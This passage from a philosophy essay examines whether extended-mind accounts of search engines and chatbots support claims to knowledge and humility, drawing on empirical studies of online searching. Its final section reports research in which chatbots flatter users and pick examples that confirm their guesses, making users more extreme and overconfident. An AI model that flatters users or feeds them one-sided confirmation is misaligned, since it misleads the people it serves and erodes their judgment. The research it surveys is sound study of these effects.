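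Smart and Clowes doubt that this works, because other kinds of integration can also make people worse thinkers. Personalised results may be biased, and people tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to process. They suggest that a person should first investigate whether a system is reliable for a particular purpose. Once she knows that it is, she can justifiably accept its answers without checking each one. They compare this to friendship, in which people get to know someone before trusting him and do not monitor him forever.

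The trust can also be narrow. Smart and Clowes asked Google ten history questions, and to the best of their knowledge every direct answer was right. They suggest that someone might trust Google for questions like these while staying wary of the links it returns. They add that ten questions are too few to generalise from.

Schwengerer (2021), in *Revisiting Online Intellectual Virtues*, accepts much of this. He agrees that he had concentrated too much on the web's dangers, and that people need intellectual virtues to find out which systems to trust. But he thinks they still need those virtues once they have found out. In his view, carefulness lies between carelessness and timidity, so a careful person will question a reliable source less often, and constantly doubting Wikipedia could be a vice. He also argues that personalisation and ease of use do harm only by making people trust too much,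 though he admits that this may be hard to prevent in practice.

Smart and Clowes's proposal seems the better one for Carter and Gordon. It keeps automatic endorsement and explains how someone could take ownership of a search engine, much as Truetemp might come to own his thermometer. But it makes the participants' missing histories even more important. Identical ratings could come from a participant who had learned where Google is reliable and from one who had always believed the top result, and only the former would have a good claim to extended knowledge.

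### Chatbots as parts of the mind

Someone who asks a chatbot for help all day easily meets the conditions of availability and access, and may accept its answers without questioning them. It is harder to show that she is justified in doing so. Smart and Clowes already worried that Google's reliability could change from one year to the next. Around 2016, Lynch asked Google what had happened to the dinosaurs and got a creationist page. Smart and Clowes asked in October 2020 and got a conventional account of the extinction. They argue that if a system keeps changing, its past success is a poor basis for trusting it automatically.

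A chatbot's answer to the same question can change within an afternoon. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) report an example in *ChatGPT, extended*, from tests they ran on an OpenAI model in December 2023. With its standard instructions, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. When they instructed it to impersonate Andy Clark, it correctly identified Otto as the man with the notebook. A user who could not see the instructions would not have known why the answers differed.

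Variation alone need not disqualify a chatbot, since biological memory also changes, and by the parity principle we should not hold a chatbot to a higher standard. False answers are the bigger problem, because they are not knowledge wherever they are stored, and an invented answer can read as smoothly as a correct one. Smart and Clowes's advice still applies, but the user would have to check the chatbot separately for each kind of question, and again when the company replaces the model.

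*ChatGPT, extended* is mainly about whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. Smart and colleagues linked a model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy. They concluded that it did not qualify, mostly because a separate app looked up the passages and passed them to the model, whereas Otto opens his own notebook. They did not all agree on how much this matters. The objection does not apply to a human user who puts her own questions to a chatbot.

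She may still deserve too little credit for a correct answer to count as knowing it. Otto's notebook returns what he put in it, but a chatbot can select the material, connect it and write the explanation. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI is likely to reduce students' cognitive activity by substituting for it. The more it replaces a student's thinking, the less credit she deserves for a correct answer and the weaker her claim to know it.

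Some philosophers think this calls for a new category. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) adopts the word "midtention", which Barandiaran and Almendros introduced for the hybrid agency that can result when a person and a language model work closely together. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* draws on distributed cognition, which studies how people and their tools share cognitive work rather than what belongs to one person's mind. Both approaches may describe a student working with a chatbot better than the story of Otto does. But Carter and Gordon's argument requires that the student can claim the knowledge as her own, and this is no longer clear if it belongs to her and the chatbot together.

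## Whether online access can make people humbler

Carter and Gordon end their talk by suggesting that constant access to the internet could help people become intellectually humble. They take their account of humility from Dennis Whitcomb and colleagues, who think it mainly means owning one's intellectual limitations. Carter and Gordon say a humble person can show this by deferring to others when she should and, as the philosopher Jason Baehr argues, by willingly letting people check her facts.

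On Whitcomb's account, a humble person can still think highly of her own mind. A chemist may know she is one of the best in her field and freely admit that she knows little history. Other accounts are stricter. Carter and Gordon cite one by Church and Samuelson, on which a high opinion of one's intellect rules out humility. If that is right, searching makes people less humble whenever it gives them such an opinion, even if they never treat anyone badly. Whitcomb's account is more forgiving, but someone who wrongly thinks she can explain glaciers can hardly own a limitation she hasn't noticed.

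Lynch (2017), in *Teaching Humility in an Age of Arrogance*, agrees that humility includes owning one's limitations, but adds that humble people also see their worldview as open to improvement by the evidence and experience of others. By this standard, someone could look up every claim she makes and still lack humility if she never thought other people could teach her anything.

### When everyone has a phone

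In their blog post, Carter and Gordon remark that you have all sorts of facts on your phone, and that so does the person next to you. The talk develops this into an argument. Suppose the facts on a man's phone count as his own knowledge, including the fact that Damascus is the oldest continuously inhabited city in the world. If he is at a dinner party, the other guests have phones too, and everyone at the table knows it. Extending his mind in this way gives him little reason to feel cleverer than the other guests, because they gain whatever he gains.

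The entitlement and interpersonal models of arrogance both start from a supposed superiority, so Carter and Gordon find it much less clear how claiming extended knowledge would make anyone arrogant on either model. They do not extend this argument to the self-delusion model. It would not work there, because someone who takes his own certainty as proof does not need to compare himself with others.

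Facts like the one about Damascus suit the argument well because anyone can find them in seconds. But people with the same access are not equally good at using it. Heersmink (2017), in *A Virtue Epistemology of the Internet*, calls skill with the internet a positional good, meaning that it gives people an advantage over those who lack it. He cites Dutch research which found that the divide, once about physical access, now includes skills. Someone who prides himself on knowing where to look can feel superior to people with the same access.

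Even people with the same access see different things. Heersmink notes that if he and his neighbour both google "social epistemology", they get different results, because Google takes account of their earlier searches. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found another cause, people's choice of search terms, which would remain even if Google treated everyone alike. They asked 768 people for their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then for the search term they would use to learn more. The terms leaned slightly towards what people already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Few people seem to do this on purpose. In a similar study about the health effects of food and drink, only 8 per cent said they had chosen a term to confirm their beliefs.

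The search term people use affects their opinions. In six further experiments with 1,658 people, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned opposite search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". After searching, people's opinions differed in the direction of their assigned term on every topic, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations.

So two people may reach opposite conclusions while each believes that they have consulted the same internet. This is close to Lynch's worry. In the extract that Big Questions Online published, he argues that the internet speeds up polarisation, partly because its analytics "get us more of the information we want". In *‘Know-It-All Society’*, a UConn Today interview about his later book, he describes "tribal arrogance", the idea that we know and they don't. Someone with this attitude need not think he is cleverer than his friends, and he may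 be glad that they have the same access, since they keep finding what he finds.

Knowing that others have access could even make him less charitable. If he thinks that everyone can find the truth about vaccines with a few taps, he may decide that people who still disagree with him are lazy or dishonest. Common access may also be what makes the daughter who read up on her father's tablets feel like the doctor's equal. Carter and Gordon's argument gives her a reason not to feel superior to other people with phones, but no reason to recognise when one of them knows more than she does.

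Leung and Urminsky measured opinions rather than arrogance, so Lynch's claim that one-sided information leads to arrogance is still a guess, though a plausible one. But their results weaken the assumption that people with the same access will think they have the same information as each other.

### The phone as a fact-checker

Carter and Gordon's other argument starts from a suggestion in Ward's 2013 dissertation that people treat the internet as an "all-knowing expert". If the mind does not extend beyond the skull, this habit makes conflation more likely, but if a phone can be part of the mind, Carter and Gordon see a benefit in it. They describe people who trust the internet and reliably get informative answers from it as "ready fact-checkers". The dinner guest can claim to know about Damascus because of his phone, but he or anyone else at the table can also use it to find out whether he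 is wrong.

Carter and Gordon argue that features of searching which would promote arrogance if cognitive internalism were true could instead promote humility on the extended view, by making it easier for people to own their limitations. They do not say that online access will "outright cause" humility.

Still, Baehr describes a person who is willing to have others check her claims, which is not quite the same as being ready to check facts. A guest who pulls out his phone to correct everyone else's dates is ready to check facts too, but few people would call him humble. For the argument to work, people have to use their phones to check their own claims, or at least take it well when somebody else checks them.

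The argument also probably doesn't fit with extended cognition. Deferring to an expert makes sense when the expert is someone else, but Inga doesn't defer to her memory when she recalls the museum's address. If Google is part of a person's mind, she is trusting herself when she trusts Google, and believing that Google knows everything comes uncomfortably close to believing that she knows everything herself.

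Carter and Gordon could reply that people own the limits of their memories all the time, as when they say "I think it's on 53rd Street, but you'd better check". Heersmink's account of humility would help them, because he thinks a humble person should ideally know the limits of her tools as well as those of her own mind. If her mind extends to her phone, some limits of her tools would also be limits of her mind. But a person who regards the internet as all-knowing does not own its limits, so the habit Carter and Gordon rely on would have to weaken before it could make her humbler in this way.

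### What happens when people check

Most internet users say they check facts online at least once a day, according to *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). They may check less often than they say, since Lynch points out in the interview that most people don't read the news stories they share. Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether checking works.

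In the first experiment, 3,006 Americans judged news articles within 48 hours of publication, while six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Participants encouraged to search online before deciding were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the others to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second experiment, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large when new participants judged the same articles three to six months later, and when the articles were about Covid-19.

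In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser plug-in that recorded their Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The effect was clear among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable news sites, and absent among those who saw only very reliable ones. The wording of a search strongly affected its results. About 9 per cent of searches were just the article's headline or web address, and 77 per cent of these returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. For a false story about an "engineered famine", 63 per cent of searches that included both words returned at least one unreliable source, while searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" returned none.

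Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that comparing people who got good and bad results does not prove causation, because those who got bad results had also searched differently. Searching raised belief in true articles too, by 15 points in the fifth experiment. Since most of the news people see is true, a habit of searching might leave them with more correct beliefs overall. This is harder to see as humility, because so much of the effect was to make people more willing to believe what they had just read.

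In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) got a more encouraging result. They tested the false claim that Zainichi Koreans, who are long-term Korean residents of Japan, make up more than 20 per cent of the country's welfare recipients. The true figure is about 1.7 per cent. After searching about the claim for five to ten minutes, 26 per cent of participants believed it, compared with 38 per cent of a group that had searched for something else. Searching reduced belief most among people who disliked South Korea, although the researchers had expected it to entrench the belief in them. About 26 per cent of these people believed the claim after searching about it, compared with 50 per cent in the comparison group.

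A smaller study with 104 participants, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, also found that people believed misleading videos less after an internet search, though they had not believed them much to begin with.

The difference probably came from what people could find. Official statistics contradicted the Japanese claim, and participants had to search for at least five minutes. Some of the false articles used phrases that reliable sites avoid, so people who searched for those phrases found other unreliable sites repeating the story. Carter and Gordon are right that the same tool can support or refute a claim, but it can refute one only if someone has published the refutation and the search terms lead to it.

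Searching led the Japanese participants to give up a false belief about their neighbours, but it also made them feel less warmly towards those neighbours. This may be because people who check a slur come across a lot of other hostile material.

A searcher may not notice when a check fails. The Cardiff University blog post *Online illusions of understanding* (2020) points out that popularity and commercial interests influence the order of search results, and that people get no signal online when they have looked far enough. Someone who has read several websites and watched some videos will probably feel that she has done her research. If the sources were bad, she ends up more confident in a mistake and thinks she has good reason to be.

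### Better searchers or better search engines

Heersmink proposes training internet users in nine intellectual virtues adapted from Baehr's work: curiosity, autonomy, humility, attentiveness, carefulness, thoroughness, open-mindedness, courage and tenacity. For example, a thorough person tries different search terms, and a courageous one looks at sites that conflict with their own views. Heersmink wants schools and universities to teach and test these virtues, as in a Danish project that let students use the internet in exams but not contact one another. He accepts that even a virtuous searcher will sometimes form false beliefs.

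Some evidence suggests that skill helps. Aslett and colleagues found that people with more digital literacy were less likely to search by pasting in a false article's headline. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, people with a negative prior bias spent more time on the search results than neutral participants if they were good at finding health information online, and less time if they were not. But participants in that study hardly changed their beliefs, so the extra time does not seem to have corrected anyone.

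A contrary view is that humility is the wrong remedy for the internet's problems. People online dismiss some sources without a hearing, which looks arrogant, and accept others on trust, which looks servile. Yet both habits often lead to knowledge. Someone who listened patiently to every flat-earther would have little time left to learn anything. On this view, it makes more sense to change the online environment than to change its users' characters.

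Leung and Urminsky's experiments give this view some support. Prompting users to correct for their narrow searches had little effect, but people changed their beliefs when the researchers built a search engine and chatbot that returned broader results. This finding also partly supports Carter and Gordon, because it suggests that many people will accept a correction if they see it. And if character is part of a person's intellectual worth, as Carter and Gordon suggest it may be, there is a reason to want humility even where a better search engine would produce the same true beliefs.

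### Chatbots that agree with their users

Carter and Gordon's talk and chapter are about searching, so applying their arguments to chatbots extends them. The argument from common access is weaker for chatbots. Anyone can open the same chatbot, but it writes a separate answer for each user in private, so the dinner guests might get different answers to the same question. The answers may also be flattering. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did.

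Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 participants to test how such agreement affects people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, one instructed to question them, or one given no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The later experiments added other models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

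The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence. These self-ratings are closer to the high opinion of oneself in Carter and Gordon's argument about arrogance than anything Fisher measured. But these chatbots had instructions to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that the standard models in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

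Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is a problem for the fact-checking argument, because a person may be willing to have her views checked and still trust only the checker that agrees with her.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose a user has some evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She tells the chatbot her current guess, and it replies with an example, d₁, that it picked to fit the guess. If she mistakes this for independent evidence, she will grow more confident with each new example. But the examples only reflect her guess, which came from d₀ in the first place. If users pick their guesses in proportion to these probabilities, then on average

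E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

As a group, then, the users get no closer to the truth, while each of them becomes surer of her own guess.

Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot gave them more sequences, and they stated a guess and their confidence in it. When the sequences came from an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Seeing sequences that did not fit their guesses made people doubt themselves, which is roughly what owning a limitation requires.

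A chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent did no worse than the ordinary one, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. So the choice of examples may matter more than the compliments. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment also suggests this, since one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Leung and Urminsky found something similar when they showed 774 people ChatGPT's answers to slanted questions. People's opinions moved in the direction the question was slanted, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

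Cheng and colleagues come nearest to measuring arrogant behaviour. In one experiment in the 2025 preprint, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Across the published experiments, with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. This reluctance is not the same as arrogance, but it is closer to arrogance than a high rating of one's ability to explain zippers is. Since both groups talked to a chatbot, the comparison cannot show whether they would have behaved better without one.

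Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who had no chatbot, and their results are more hopeful. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing, forecasting and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they leaned, and then some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic by Conlon and Schwardmann's measures, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push these people further apart.

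A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but it still did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it gave people enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, the conversations improved participants' accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, but also raised their confidence that they had decided well by 0.14.
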